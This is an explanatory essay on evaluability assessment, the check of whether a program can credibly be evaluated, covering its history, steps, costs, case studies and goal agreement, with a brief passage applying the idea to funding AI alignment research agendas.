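# Evaluability assessment: checking whether a program can be judged, and what the check says about alignment research agendas

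## Why programs came to be checked before they were evaluated

An evaluability assessment is a short inquiry, made before a program is evaluated, into whether an evaluation would be credible and useful. Assessors look at whether those involved agree on the program's goals, whether its activities could plausibly achieve them, whether anyone could measure the results, and whether anyone would act on the findings. Joseph Wholey and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, developed the method in the 1970s, after US federal agencies had paid for many evaluations of social programs and learned little from them. Public health bodies, aid agencies and governments elsewhere have since adopted it. An assessment costs less than an evaluation but cannot replace one, because its standard of evidence is too low to show that a program works (Leviton, Khan and colleagues,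 2010, *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices*).

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a town starts a program of free cycling lessons for all its ten-year-olds because too many children are getting hurt on the roads. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the US government has no standard definition of "program"; it may be an activity, project, function or policy. But a program needs an identifiable purpose or set of objectives, because otherwise an evaluator has nothing to judge it against.

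The town pays for two instructors and some bicycles, the instructors give each class six lessons, and 400 children finish the course by the end of the year. Those 400 trained children are the program's output, which is what it directly produces. An outcome is a change that follows from the output, such as children looking over their shoulders before they turn and, later, fewer injured children. A program can deliver all its outputs and still have no outcomes. The town council cannot watch every child ride, so somebody has to choose an indicator, an observable quantity taken as a sign that an output or outcome has occurred. One indicator would be the number of hospital admissions of cyclists aged ten to twelve. Its value in the year before the lessons began is the baseline.

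The lessons rest on a program theory, an account of how the activities are supposed to lead to the goal. Here the theory is roughly that the lessons teach certain skills, the children go on using them when no instructor is watching, and most injuries come from mistakes that these skills prevent. Any of these assumptions could be false. If most injuries come from drivers who fail to look, even excellent lessons will change little. Evaluators also call a program theory a theory of change, and a logic model is a diagram of it that runs from resources through activities and outputs to outcomes.

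An impact evaluation tests whether a program caused a change in the outcomes it aims at. The town could do this by giving the lessons to half its schools this year and the other half next year, then comparing the two groups. Comparing admissions before and after the lessons would not be enough, because admissions could also fall in a wet summer, when children cycle less.

But suppose the whole town has only about six such admissions in an ordinary year. Chance alone would then move the yearly count anywhere between two and eleven. Preventing a third of all injuries would be a real success, but it would lower the expected count only from six to four, and the evaluator could not detect that from one year's figures. She would report that she had found no effect. She might also find that the stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the program or its evaluation, disagree about its goal.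 The council wants fewer injuries. The head teachers joined because they want more children to cycle to school, which could well increase injuries. Whichever goal she measures, somebody will object that it was the wrong one. Checking the hospital's figures and making a few telephone calls would have uncovered both problems before anyone paid for a study.

### The evaluations that found nothing

In the 1960s the US federal government started many programs to reduce poverty and improve education, transport, housing and health care, and agencies hired evaluators to find out what the programs achieved. Federal spending on program evaluation was an estimated $20 million in 1969 and more than $130 million in 1974. Evaluation as a management tool had come from the Department of Defense and NASA, where success could be as easy to recognise as an astronaut's return from the moon. Anti-poverty programs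 had no comparable event to show whether they had succeeded.

Trevisan and Huang (2003), in *Evaluability Assessment*, a short guide to the method, recount that the studies showed little effect and gave managers and policymakers little they could use, so some people began to doubt whether evaluation was worth the money. Part of the trouble is that a finding of "no effect" is ambiguous. The program may have run as planned and failed, it may never have run properly, or it may have worked but the study had no chance of detecting the effect, as with the six hospital admissions. A decision maker who reads only the headline result cannot tell these cases apart, though they call for different decisions.

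When Wholey and his colleagues looked into the null results, they found many of the second kind. Debra Rog, who wrote her dissertation on the method, lists programs that were half developed or not in place at all, vague and unrealistic goals that had served mainly to obtain funding, and outcome measures that key stakeholders had never fully agreed on. Leviton and colleagues add programs that gave each participant too little for anyone to hope for a change in outcomes. Trevisan and Huang note that evaluators sometimes struggled even to identify the official responsible for a program.

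Pamela Horst, Joe Nay, John Scanlon and Wholey had published the diagnosis in 1974 in "Program Management and the Federal Evaluator", part of a symposium on program evaluation in *Public Administration Review* (Poland, Horst and colleagues, 1974). They blamed the programs and the people in charge of them more than the evaluators' technique. Many programs, they argued, lacked definition, because nobody had described the problem, the intervention or the expected results clearly enough to be measured. Many lacked a clear logic, in that the assumptions linking spending to activities, activities to an immediate outcome, and that outcome to a wider impact were too vague to test. And many lacked management, because those in charge had no motivation, ability or authority to act on an evaluator's findings.

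Unlike the other complaints, the one about management can't be addressed by a better study design. The town's cycling course could have a precise goal, a sound theory and excellent hospital data, but an evaluation would still be a waste if the council had already promised to keep the lessons whatever happened. Havens (1981), then in charge of program evaluation at GAO, similarly said that evaluation serves little purpose if it is separate from the management of the program.

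It is hard to say how far the diagnosis explains the null results. Some of the programs probably did not work, and even carefully designed studies of the period often found only minimal effects. The diagnosis was also convenient for evaluators, because it moved much of the blame for useless studies onto the programs. Still, it need not be right about most programs to justify checking first. If a fair share of the studies dealt with programs that barely existed, a cheap inquiry beforehand would have saved money. Leviton and colleagues say that many millions of dollars were spent on such "no-effect" conclusions, and that evaluations of this kind also discouraged innovation.

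### Wholey's definition and the OECD's

Wholey set out the remedy in his 1979 book, *Evaluation: Promise and Performance*. An evaluability assessment has four tasks in the definition that Trevisan and Huang reproduce. The assessor explores the objectives, expectations and information needs of program managers and policymakers. She also explores what Wholey called "program reality", meaning what the staff actually do, regardless of what the documents describe. She then judges how likely the activities are to make measurable progress toward the objectives, and how much management is likely to use the information from an evaluation.

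He wanted the assessment to produce two things. The first is a set of objectives, side effects and performance indicators that the parties agree on and for which the program "can realistically be held accountable". For the cycling course, the council and the head teachers might settle on safer riding as the objective, more cycling as a side effect to watch, and a riding test six months after the lessons as the indicator, because the hospital figures are too small to use. The second is a set of options for management to change the activities, the objectives or the uses of information in ways that would probably improve the program's performance. The town might double the number of lessons, or drop the claim about injuries.

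So Wholey's assessment could change the program as well as improve the evaluation. Practitioners still disagree about whether changing the program is part of the method's purpose. Leviton and colleagues treat program improvement as one of its main benefits and like its other name, "exploratory evaluation", partly because managers find that name less threatening. What Works Scotland's *Evaluability Assessment* (2018), a briefing based on work for Scottish public bodies, takes a narrower view, in which the method is for developing evaluation plans and developing the intervention is a separate job. DFID's *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), a literature review by the consultant Rick Davies for the UK's Department for International Development, takes a position between these. Davies rejects the name "exploratory evaluation" as confusing, but he accepts that an assessment may force a redesign,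 because many evaluability problems begin in a weak project design.

The most widely used definition today comes from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries whose development committee sets common standards for aid. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines evaluability as the "extent to which an intervention can be evaluated in a reliable and credible fashion". This definition makes evaluability a matter of degree and does not specify how to assess it. It also omits Wholey's concern with whether management would use the findings, although the glossary's entry on evaluation states that the information should be useful as well as credible.

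A note to the OECD definition is relevant to research and other uncertain work. According to the note, assessors in some cases review a proposed intervention early to see whether its objectives are adequately defined and its results verifiable. If the intervention is complex or highly uncertain, they may instead conclude that it needs another kind of evaluation, one that helps its managers adapt as they go. The glossary's example is developmental evaluation, in which evaluators give staff feedback in real time or close to it. A program that isn't ready for an impact evaluation may therefore be ready for another kind.

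The DFID review distinguishes two senses of evaluability. Evaluability in principle depends on whether anyone could evaluate the program given its goals and program theory as they now stand. Evaluability in practice depends on the data, and on the systems and staff that supply them. If the town has a clear theory of how its lessons prevent injuries but the hospital does not record which patients were cyclists, the course is evaluable in principle but not in practice. The hospital can fix this by changing a form and waiting a year or two. If the hospital keeps perfect records but the council's stated aim is "a vibrant cycling culture", the council has to decide what it means, because more data will not help. Davies recommends that an assessor examine both kinds of evaluability, along with how useful an evaluation is likely to be, which was Wholey's concern.

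### Rise, decline and revival

The method spread first where Wholey had influence. He was a senior planning and evaluation official at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare during the Carter administration, and the department promoted assessments as a way to spend the 1 per cent of program funds it had set aside for evaluation. The National Institute of Justice and the National Bureau of Standards also used the method. Leviton and colleagues report a count of more than 50 assessments in the late 1970s and the 1980s, 33 of them between 1980 and 1985. After Wholey left government, the same count includes only eight for the fifteen years from 1986 to 2000.

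Trevisan and Huang cite two earlier writers who link the method's decline to the departure of its main advocates from federal agencies. If they are right, the method depended on a few people and had not become routine. The figure of eight is probably too low. Managers and local stakeholders are the main readers of these assessments, and Leviton and colleagues observe that many notable ones appear only in reports and at meetings, not in peer-reviewed journals.

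Federal law helped bring the method back. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required US agencies to measure their performance to show that they were using funds effectively. From 2002, the Office of Management and Budget, which advises the president on the federal budget, also required agencies to use a standard rating tool for their programs. An agency that must report progress against its objectives has a reason to find out early whether that progress can be measured. In public health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had by 2004 given guidance on the method to 402 staff of governments and other organisations working on HIV prevention. Evaluators of efforts against childhood obesity used assessments to identify which policies and programs at 48 sites most deserved a full evaluation.

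Aid agencies took up evaluability assessment a little later. DFID's evaluation department paid for twelve assessments in 2012 alone, and within about a year five international organisations, including the International Labour Organization and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, developed their own guidance. For his review, Davies collected 133 documents from 1979 to 2012, 44 per cent of them produced by development agencies. He saw a marked increase in the last five years of that period. His online list, *A Bibliography on Evaluability Assessment* (2012), had reached 150 items by March 2018. That is modest growth, though publications are a poor guide to how much the method is used, for the reason Leviton and colleagues give. In Scotland, What Works Scotland counted at least fifteen assessments by 2018, on subjects from free school meals to the box of baby supplies the government gives new parents.

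As the method spread, it was applied to more kinds of work. The DFID review found assessments of country strategies, partnerships, legislation and whole portfolios of projects. Trevisan and Huang illustrate the method with an example close to research funding, the Georgia Research Alliance. The alliance brought together six universities in the US state of Georgia and recruited prominent scientists to them, hoping this would lead to commercial products and economic growth. It had been running for several years without a formal evaluation plan when a team assessed its evaluability in the 1990s. The universities saw the alliance as a way to do more research, while the businesses wanted products to sell. Significant results came 7 to 15 years after a partnership began, and the links between investment and outcome were indirect and subject to outside influences such as the business cycle. The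 team still proposed periodic assessments for the managers and stakeholders, and a comprehensive evaluation for the policymakers.

Anyone who pays for AI alignment research has a similar problem, probably in a harder form. An alignment research agenda is a sustained line of research meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers on one agenda might study a network's internal computations to learn why it gives the answers it gives, while researchers on another might look for ways people can supervise systems more capable than they are. The outputs of an agenda are papers, tools and trained researchers. The outcome it aims for is that advanced systems behave as intended, which nobody can observe until those systems are built. Funders have to decide well before then, because grants come up for renewal and the researchers and computing time that go to one agenda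 are not available to another. If the first clear sign that an agenda has failed is the misbehaviour of a powerful system already in use, the money is gone and there may be little time to try something else. A funder can ask much earlier what the researchers are trying to achieve, what steps they expect will get them there, and what they would expect to observe along the way if they were wrong.

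## How an assessment is carried out

Most of the work in an evaluability assessment consists of reading documents, talking to people and redrawing a diagram. Published guides divide this work into four to ten steps. Davies compared several of them in his review for DFID and declined to recommend one over the others. Most of the tasks are the same across the guides. The team finds out who would use an evaluation, decides how much of the program to cover, works out how the program is supposed to succeed and checks whether the staff run it that way.

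### From the first meeting to the report

The team starts with the people who would use an evaluation. For the cycling lessons, that means the council, which might want to know whether to pay for another three years. The council needs to give the assessment some time and say what it would do with an answer. Trevisan and Huang report that M. F. Smith, who published a book on the method in 1989, recommends a work group of seven to nine people from the program's administration and its main stakeholder groups. By the end of this step, the team should have a clear purpose and a group willing to finish the work. If the councillor who controls the money won't take part, the team should resolve that before continuing.

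The team then decides whether to assess the whole program or only one component, district or objective. In the town, somebody has to decide whether a scheme that lends bicycles to poorer families counts as part of the lessons. A short statement of scope is enough, though the team may have to revise it later, for instance if it learns that few children can practise at home without a borrowed bicycle.

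Once the scope is settled, the team reads the program's documents, such as the authorising legislation, grant applications, earlier audits and internal memos. Trevisan and Huang advise asking for access as early as possible, because disorganised files often cause delays. The documents give a first account of what the designers intended, and often some idea of the politics. They may also contradict each other. If the town promised fewer injuries in its grant application and more cyclists in its press release, the team can start the interviews by asking about the difference.

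The team usually interviews the program manager, the funder or the official responsible for oversight first, then staff, participants and other organisations the program affects. It compares what each group believes the program is for and what each wants from an evaluation. If the groups seriously disagree about goals, the team goes back to the people it interviewed first. Leviton and colleagues warn that some disagreements come from self-interest or ideology and may never go away, but they think the team can still inform the debate by describing the program and looking at how it runs.

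Some teams hold workshops instead of interviews. *Evaluability assessment: An application in a complex community improvement setting* (Brunner, Craig and Watson, 2019) describes an assessment of Thriving Places, a ten-year effort to improve deprived neighbourhoods in Glasgow. The researchers first met seven senior planners and thirteen local staff separately, to reveal any differences between the two groups. The groups largely agreed, and the researchers brought them together for the next workshop. The arguments that arose were about wording. Some participants wanted public bodies to allocate resources according to "community needs", others according to "community-defined priorities", and the final text uses "community-defined needs and priorities". A compromise like this lets the work continue, but it may only postpone the disagreement until an evaluator has to choose what to measure.

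The team draws a logic model from the documents and interviews and shows it to the stakeholders, who usually want to change it. Leviton and colleagues regard this as a good sign. Stakeholders who don't correct the model may not have read it closely. Trevisan and Huang warn against taking the model too seriously, because a program can reasonably have more than one theory and many programs do not run in a straight line from activity to outcome. The team can move on once there is general agreement on the model.

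The team then visits the program to watch some activities and talk to a small sample of staff or participants. Leviton and colleagues call this "scouting" the program's reality. In the town, the team might find that the instructors cancel lessons when it rains, so that most children get four lessons instead of six, or that they teach only in the playground and never on a road. Neither fact would appear in the council's documents. The team revises the model to match what it saw and takes it back to the stakeholders, who may decide to change the lessons or to expect less from them.

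The final report covers whether the program could plausibly reach its goals, what needs further development, whether a full evaluation is feasible and what forms it could take. It also criticises the data the program collects. Leviton and colleagues add that the written record can protect the evaluator. Stakeholders who dislike a result tend to say that the evaluator measured the wrong thing, which is harder to claim when a document shows that they agreed to the measure.

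### Six steps, ten steps and a loop

Wholey divided the procedure into six steps and Smith into ten. The two lists match only roughly.

| Part of the work | Wholey | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and scope | 1. Involve the intended users | 1. Determine the purpose, secure commitment and form a work group<br>2. Set the program's boundaries |
| The program as intended | 2. Clarify the intended program | 3. Analyse documents<br>4. Develop the program theory<br>5. Interview stakeholders<br>6. Describe how they see the program<br>7. Identify their needs, concerns and differences |
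| The program as it runs | 3. Explore program reality | No separate step |
| Judgement | 4. Agree on changes to activities or goals | 8. Determine whether the program model is plausible<br>9. Draw conclusions and make recommendations |
| What follows | 5. Explore evaluation designs<br>6. Agree on evaluation priorities and uses | 10. Plan how to use the findings |

Smith devotes three steps to the stakeholders' views, while Wholey has a single step for clarifying the whole intended program. Wholey has a separate step for finding out what the program is actually doing, which a team following Smith's list learns from documents, staff and interviews. The lack of a separate step seems a weakness in Smith's version, because programs that existed only on paper were among the main reasons for inventing the method. Wholey also devotes two steps to planning the evaluation, while Smith's assessment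 may lead to an evaluation, a revision of the program or no action.

Leviton and colleagues, who had conducted more than 100 assessments by 2010, find Wholey's list "overly linear". In their experience the process is a loop, which they draw as a flow chart. It starts with the users and the scope, followed by the documents and the consultations. The team then checks whether the stakeholders agree on the goals, creates or revises the logic model, and checks whether the stakeholders agree on the model. Feedback to the manager and a look at the program itself can lead to another revision before the team writes its report. The chart also has two exits that lead away from an evaluation, "develop program" and "stop".

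The process has been compared to the board game Chutes and Ladders. If the stakeholders disagree fundamentally about goals, or the program is implausible, the team starts over or ends the assessment. If the resources are too small or the activities don't suit the purpose, the program goes back into development. The team may also decide against an evaluation because nobody can collect the data or the users cannot agree on meaningful measures.

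The objection applies more to how Wholey's list looks on the page than to what practitioners do. Trevisan and Huang say that a team may also omit or reorder some of Smith's ten steps. But the loop matters for planning, because a team that allows time for only one draft of the logic model will run short if the visit to the program shows that the draft was wrong. The chart is also useful because it includes "stop" as a legitimate result. A funder who expects every assessment to end in an evaluation pressures the team to find the program ready.

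A third outcome is that decision makers learn their program is plausible and carry on without ever testing whether it works. Leviton and colleagues note that this sometimes happens. They accept it as a stopgap when money is short, but do not consider it a desirable use of the method.

### Who does it, how long it takes and what it costs

Davies recommends an independent assessor who neither manages the program nor expects to win the evaluation contract. A firm that hopes to do the evaluation has a reason to play down the obstacles. He found one case where a company concluded that the evaluation it had been hired to carry out was not feasible, but it lost nothing by saying so because it held a larger contract covering several projects. He also thinks an outside assessor should examine which evaluation designs are feasible but leave the choice to the evaluators, who may not agree with a design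 that someone else has picked.

The assessor also needs evaluation expertise to help with data and methods, and knowledge of the subject to judge whether the expected effects are plausible. Long experience seems to matter less. Leviton and colleagues describe four public health students who, as a class assignment, assessed a program that taught children about their organs in the hope that they would live more healthily. The manager saw it as health education, the teachers as help with the science curriculum and the funder as good publicity. The students could not settle the disagreement, but they drew a model that included all three aims and watched the program. They concluded that it was unlikely to change anyone's lifestyle, though it might help with the science curriculum and bring good publicity.

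Using Smith's work group makes an assessment somewhat less independent, because the group's members come from the program and its stakeholders. Insiders know things an outsider would take weeks to discover, and they are more likely to act on findings they helped produce. But they are also less likely to conclude that the program makes no sense. An outside assessor who consults a group of insiders but writes the conclusions alone would avoid most of this problem.

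The available figures on time and cost are old. In the 1970s an American assessment took between two weeks and a year. In 2013 Davies examined 29 examples from international development agencies. The reported times ranged from two days to four months, and one week was perhaps the most common, but almost half the documents gave no figure. The quickest were desk assessments, which rely on documents alone. The Inter-American Development Bank took an estimated two days for each of its desk assessments, and DFID took five. Davies suggested allowing five days for a desk assessment and up to two weeks for one on site. Consultation accounts for most of the difference. A Swedish aid study published in 2000 estimated that each group of stakeholders needs about a day and that there are usually at least three groups.

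Costs follow the same pattern. As of 2013, DFID's desk assessments cost an average of £4,000, or £800 a day, and the Australian aid agency's assessments in Indonesia, which included fieldwork, cost an average of A$8,000 in fees alone. A 2008 assessment for UNICEF in Tanzania, with two weeks of fieldwork, cost US$14,766. Three figures from three agencies are limited evidence, and Davies found none for the large assessments that covered several countries. But even if costs today are several times higher, they would still be small compared with those of most evaluations.

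### The Georgia Research Alliance

Most published cases concern services such as health education, where an evaluator can hope to see results within a few years. The case of the Georgia Research Alliance, which involves six universities and their business partners, is a better guide to assessing a research program. Youtie, Bozeman and Shapira (1999) published the case in *Using an evaluability assessment to select methods*, and Trevisan and Huang summarise it.

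The alliance invested in fields such as advanced telecommunications, environmental technology and human genetics, and gave extra money to the scientists it recruited. As part of a move to tie budgets to performance, the state asked the three researchers for an evaluation plan that an outside evaluator could carry out. The alliance had no such plan, no wide agreement on objectives, and no common account of how its parts fitted together.

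The team first reviewed how other US states evaluated their technology programs, and identified eleven methods and the strengths and limits of each for research and development. Then it interviewed leading faculty members, university administrators and business executives, whose views of the alliance differed, sometimes dramatically. The universities wanted research and the companies wanted products, so they would have disagreed about whether a professor who published a lot but licensed nothing was a success.

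The lag of 7 to 15 years meant a single evaluation would not work. An evaluator who looked for commercial products after 5 years would probably have found very few, even if the alliance was on track. Good sales and job figures after 15 years would not have shown that the alliance caused them, because the business cycle also affected both.

The team went ahead with a two-part plan, although a strict reading of the flow chart might have sent it back to the start because of the disagreement about goals. Managers and stakeholders could follow the work through periodic assessments, and a comprehensive evaluation for policymakers would cover whether the whole investment was worthwhile. The plan combined several of the eleven methods so that the strengths of one could make up for the limits of another. It did not settle what the alliance was for, but it gave each group information it could use while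 the long-term results were still years away.

A later audit shows how much an assessment depends on good records. In 2012 the state Senate's Appropriations Committee asked auditors what the alliance had achieved with about $565 million of state money since 1990. *Georgia Research Alliance* (2013) describes positive effects, but incomplete historical data and a reliance on the alliance's own surveys had "partially hindered" a full assessment. The auditors could count outputs fairly well, linking 112 of the 145 researchers funded by the alliance to 179 patents issued between 2000 and 2012, but outcomes were harder to measure. Of 133 start-up companies that the alliance had supported, 95 were still active in 2011, but only 59 had the data needed to estimate their economic impact. Economists estimated it at 389 jobs and roughly $50 million, and advised caution. The auditors also counted 619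 jobs at a larger set of the companies, but could not say how many were due to the alliance, because its money was only part of what the companies had received.

So more than a decade after the assessment, the state still had no firm answer to the question it cared about most. The alliance had improved its data in the five years before the audit, but it could not collect what it had missed earlier. With such a long lag, a program has to start recording its baseline and early results long before anyone can use them. The alliance now claims on its website, in *Bringing discovery to life*, that $728 million in state funds since 1991 has attracted $16 billion in grants, venture capital and other money. Like the job figures, this claim doesn't show how much the state funding caused, because some of that money would presumably have come to Georgia anyway.

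The alliance found ways to act on early evidence. From 2009 it split its grants for start-ups into smaller payments and released each one only when the project had met a milestone. In the same year it closed a scheme that matched what private companies paid universities for research, because the first awards had not led to further contracts. The managers had expected this intermediate result within a few years, so when it did not appear they could stop without waiting for the long-term effect on the economy.

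### Assessments published in 2026

Health researchers have recently used the method at very different stages of a program. The most ambitious example comes from VAX-TRUST, a European Union project on vaccine hesitancy (the delay or refusal of available vaccines). Partners in Finland, Belgium, Poland, Italy, Portugal, the Czech Republic and the UK each designed an intervention to prepare health professionals for conversations with hesitant people. Beja, Morais and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluability assessment as a design tool for complex health interventions* how a team in Lisbon assessed the designs before anyone put them into practice.

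The Lisbon team worked from documents, using a checklist based on those of international agencies, and left contact with local stakeholders to the partners. It first examined the general framework for all seven countries. The theory was sound, but the framework did not explain clearly how to turn it into an intervention. After the framework's designers adopted most of the team's recommendations, the team applied the checklist to the seven draft plans and asked for measurable objectives, a clear target population, indicators and a plan for dealing with risks such as slow recruitment. The partners could accept each recommendation, accept it in part or reject it.

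The team judged six of the seven plans evaluable, and the partners carried out all six. The seventh lacked important elements, and its partners did not finish in time. The clearest evidence that the assessment had identified real problems comes from one of the six plans, whose planners accepted six of eleven recommendations, partly accepted three and rejected two. The five they did not fully accept concerned indicators and monitoring. The evaluators later reported that the lack of clear indicators had made the intervention harder to implement and evaluate.

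The wider claim, that the assessment improved the interventions, has weaker support. The Lisbon team judged its own advice by comparing its recommendations with the later evaluation reports. If a report did not mention a topic, the team took this as a possible sign that the recommendation had worked, but the topic may never have been a problem. The team also had no unassessed plans for comparison. Beja and colleagues present the use of the method at the design stage as novel, but in 2013 Davies had already described the Inter-American Development Bank doing much the same. They acknowledge possible harms, including delays from repeated revisions, stakeholders who tire of consultation, and design changes that no longer fit the baseline indicators.

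*Co-creating a program theory and evaluability assessment* (Tibbs, Dwan-O'Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Irish team assessed an existing service, Jigsaw Live Chat. Launched in 2020, the service offers young people a single online conversation with a mental health professional. The team reviewed national reports and the service's own data, then held two three-hour online workshops, with thirteen staff at the first and eight at the second. Participants posted anonymous notes on a shared screen, which made it easier to speak freely in front of managers. The team drafted a program theory after the first workshop, revised it at the second and sent it round for comment before recommending how to evaluate the service.

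Only staff attended these workshops, so the resulting theory describes the service as they understand it. Tibbs and colleagues cite a study of a similar Australian service in which only 52.9 per cent of the chats examined followed the service's own framework. If practice in Ireland varies as much, an evaluator would need to check a sample of real conversations before relying on the theory.

A Danish team also tried out its evaluation plan. In *Evaluability and feasibility of an intervention combining gaming and social activities*, Grew, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2026) assessed eHOOD, an after-school program that uses teenagers' interest in gaming to encourage exercise and friendships. Between August and December 2022, a working group followed a five-step version of the Glasgow procedure, with visits to the club where the program would run. The group included a manager from the company that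 had developed eHOOD and people from two firms whose data platform and activity sensors the study would test. All three companies had an interest in going ahead, although the lead researcher made the final decisions about the evaluation and the companies took no part in analysing the results.

The group agreed to proceed to a small study with thirteen teenagers, but several parts of the plan soon failed. The coach was supposed to give out the questionnaires, but this disrupted the sessions, so the researchers gave them out instead. As a result, they collected the baseline data after the program had started. Nine participants provided a full week of sensor data at baseline, and only two did so at the end. Grew and colleagues still consider eHOOD ready for a larger evaluation once they change some of the measures and how they collect data.

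## Whether the goals are agreed and the theory plausible

An assessor has to begin with the goals, because nobody can tell whether six cycling lessons are enough without knowing what they should achieve. People rarely disagree openly about a program's goals, because the official wording is usually broad enough for everybody to accept. Differences appear only when somebody asks what the wording means in practice.

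### What counts as agreement

Public health planners often write an objective in four parts, which Leviton and colleagues give as how much, of what, for whom and by when. The aim "safer cycling for children" includes only the second and third parts. A complete version might be to cut hospital admissions of cyclists aged ten to twelve by a third within five years. Someone who accepted the short version may well object to the complete one. The council may need results before its next budget, and a hospital doctor may care about head injuries but not broken wrists.

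For the purposes of an evaluation, stakeholders agree if they would all reach the same verdict, success or failure, from the same results. An assessor can check this by describing some possible results and asking for reactions. Suppose twice as many children cycle to school after the lessons and the number of injuries stays the same. The head teachers would be delighted, since each journey is now about half as dangerous. But the council promised fewer injuries and might call the program a failure.

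Agreement matters most among those who would act on the findings and those who could discredit them afterwards, though it doesn't have to be unanimous. An assessor who talks only to the program's supporters will overestimate agreement, so Davies includes a question in his checklist for DFID about how visible the views of likely dissenters are.

The checklist also covers consistency between documents. If the design and the progress reports describe the theory of change differently, one of them may just be out of date. Davies points out that when a project has several partners, they may have to work out its objectives through discussion as the work goes on. Interviews show whether the difference between documents reflects a real disagreement. It does if the manager and the funder each cite the document that suits them, but if both describe the newest version, little more than the paperwork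 needs correcting.

It helps to interview people separately and ask what they expect to change before showing them the official wording, because most people will politely accept it. The goals nobody mentions are also informative. If the town's grant application promised fewer injuries but no instructor mentions them, the promise probably had more to do with getting the grant than with the lessons.

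Programs with many partners sometimes need a more formal procedure. Leviton and colleagues describe concept mapping, which William Trochim and his colleagues developed. A broad range of participants suggest important features of the program and possible subjects for an evaluation, then rate them for importance and feasibility. The researchers map how the ideas cluster, and the participants discuss the map. The procedure has helped coalitions settle on a plan, but it takes three rounds and some participants find it a burden. Its developers advise against using it where people can easily reach consensus on their own. It also doesn't include a visit to the program, so participants may agree on a wrong account of it.

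### Disagreement about the end, the route or the measure

The council wants fewer injuries and the head teachers want more cycling, so they disagree about the goal. A local police officer who joined the discussion might share the council's goal but disagree about how to reach it, because she thinks only slower traffic will reduce injuries.

An evaluation can help settle an argument about the route, because that argument is about facts. The officer's doubt is therefore a reason to hold an evaluation, and the team should add it to the logic model as an assumption to check. The team could ask the hospital or the police to record what caused each accident. If drivers caused most of them, the officer is probably right. The council can't use accident records to decide whether it ought to value fewer injuries above more cycling.

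People who agree on the goal and how to reach it may still disagree about how to measure success, which Leviton and colleagues list as a separate problem. The instructors might prefer a riding test and the council the hospital figures. This is usually the easiest disagreement to resolve, since an evaluator can often collect both. But a disagreement about measures sometimes hides one about goals. A head teacher who objects to counting hospital admissions may have a technical complaint about small numbers, or he may not want the lessons judged by injuries at all. The assessor can ask him what he would conclude if riding scores and injuries both rose. If he would still be satisfied, his goal is different from the council's.

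Disagreements about goals that come from self-interest or ideology may never go away, because more information gives people little reason to change their minds. A program that hands out clean needles to drug users can reduce infections without reducing drug use, but infection figures will not persuade someone who thinks any help with drug use is wrong. Disagreements that come from self-interest can be just as hard to resolve, because the parties were often able to cooperate only because the goal was vague. The universities and companies in the Georgia Research Alliance could both support "research that helps the economy" as long as nobody asked whether papers or products counted for more.

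An assessor who finds such a disagreement can stop, or she can recommend an evaluation that reports on each goal separately and leaves the people in charge to weigh them. Separate reporting works only if they will accept a mixed result. If the council needs a yes or no to decide on funding, someone with authority has to choose the goal first.

### Evaluating without the stated goals

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who became one of the main theorists of evaluation, questioned in the early 1970s whether evaluators need to know a program's goals at all. In what he called goal-free evaluation, the evaluator avoids learning what the program is meant to achieve. She finds out what effects it actually has and judges them by the needs of the people it affects. Scriven thought that an evaluator who knows the goals tends to look for the intended effects and miss the others. Calling an effect a "side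 effect" also makes it sound minor, though it may matter more to the people affected than any intended one.

A goal-free evaluator in the town would talk to children and parents and watch the roads. She might find that more children cycle to school, that some parents have given up driving them, and that children without a bicycle feel left out. She would not have to wait for the council and the head teachers to agree on the program's goals. If goal-free evaluation works, a lack of agreed goals is a weak reason for refusing to evaluate a program.

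The objection is right about unintended effects, and Wholey's procedure partly allows for them, since he wanted the parties to list important side effects as well as objectives. But goal-free evaluation does not remove the disagreement, because the evaluator still has to decide which needs count and how much. If she reports more cycling and the same number of injuries, the council and the head teachers will have the same argument about her report as they would have had about the goals.

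An impact evaluation often needs a baseline, and nobody can collect one for every effect a program might have. An evaluator who waits to see which effects appear will often find that no baseline exists for them. If she measures many outcomes, some will appear to change by chance. With twenty unrelated outcomes and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, a program that does nothing has a 64 per cent chance of showing at least one "effect".

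Goal-free evaluation therefore seems most useful as a supplement to evaluation against agreed goals, for instance as an early look at a program by somebody who has not read the plan. It can reveal outcomes that deserve a proper test later. It is a poor substitute for agreed goals when a funder wants to know whether a program has done what it promised. A goal-free evaluator also cannot ask beforehand whether the activities are sufficient, because that depends on what they are meant to achieve.

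### Plausibility analysis

In plausibility analysis, an assessor judges whether a program could achieve its stated outcomes with its time, resources and activities, in its setting. Leviton and colleagues call this the core of deciding whether something can be evaluated. The assessor may draw on published research, reviews of other programs, managers' experience and common sense. She also has to consider how consistently staff carry out the activities, since a sound plan may be implausible as delivered.

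The assessor first looks for gaps in the causal chain. In the DFID checklist, the chain should run unbroken from the intervening organisation to the final impact. A chain that goes straight from "children attend lessons" to "fewer injuries" leaves out whether the children learn anything, whether they use it when riding alone, and whether what they learn prevents the accidents that actually happen. Once these steps are written down, someone can look for evidence on each. Davies also has the assessor identify the links that matter most for success, so that an evaluation can concentrate on them.

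A chain with no gaps can still have too small an effect. Suppose nine in ten of the town's children finish the lessons, and half of those still look over their shoulders when riding alone. Suppose 40 per cent of injuries come from the mistakes the lessons address, and the skill prevents half of these when a child uses it. The expected reduction in injuries is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. With six admissions a year, this is about one fewer admission every two years.

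On the same figures, even if every trained child used the skill and it never failed, the lessons could prevent at most 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent, of the injuries. The council's target of a one-third reduction therefore needs nearly perfect results at every step. All these inputs are guesses, and an assessor might defend a figure twice as high for some of them. But no reasonable change to what the children remember would make up for most injuries having other causes. The town would do better to lower the target or add something for drivers.

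Time matters as well as strength. If the goal is ten years away and the grant lasts three, the assessor has to ask which earlier outcome should appear before the grant ends. Leviton and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis as a program and its setting change, because an objective that was realistic under the original budget may not be after a cut.

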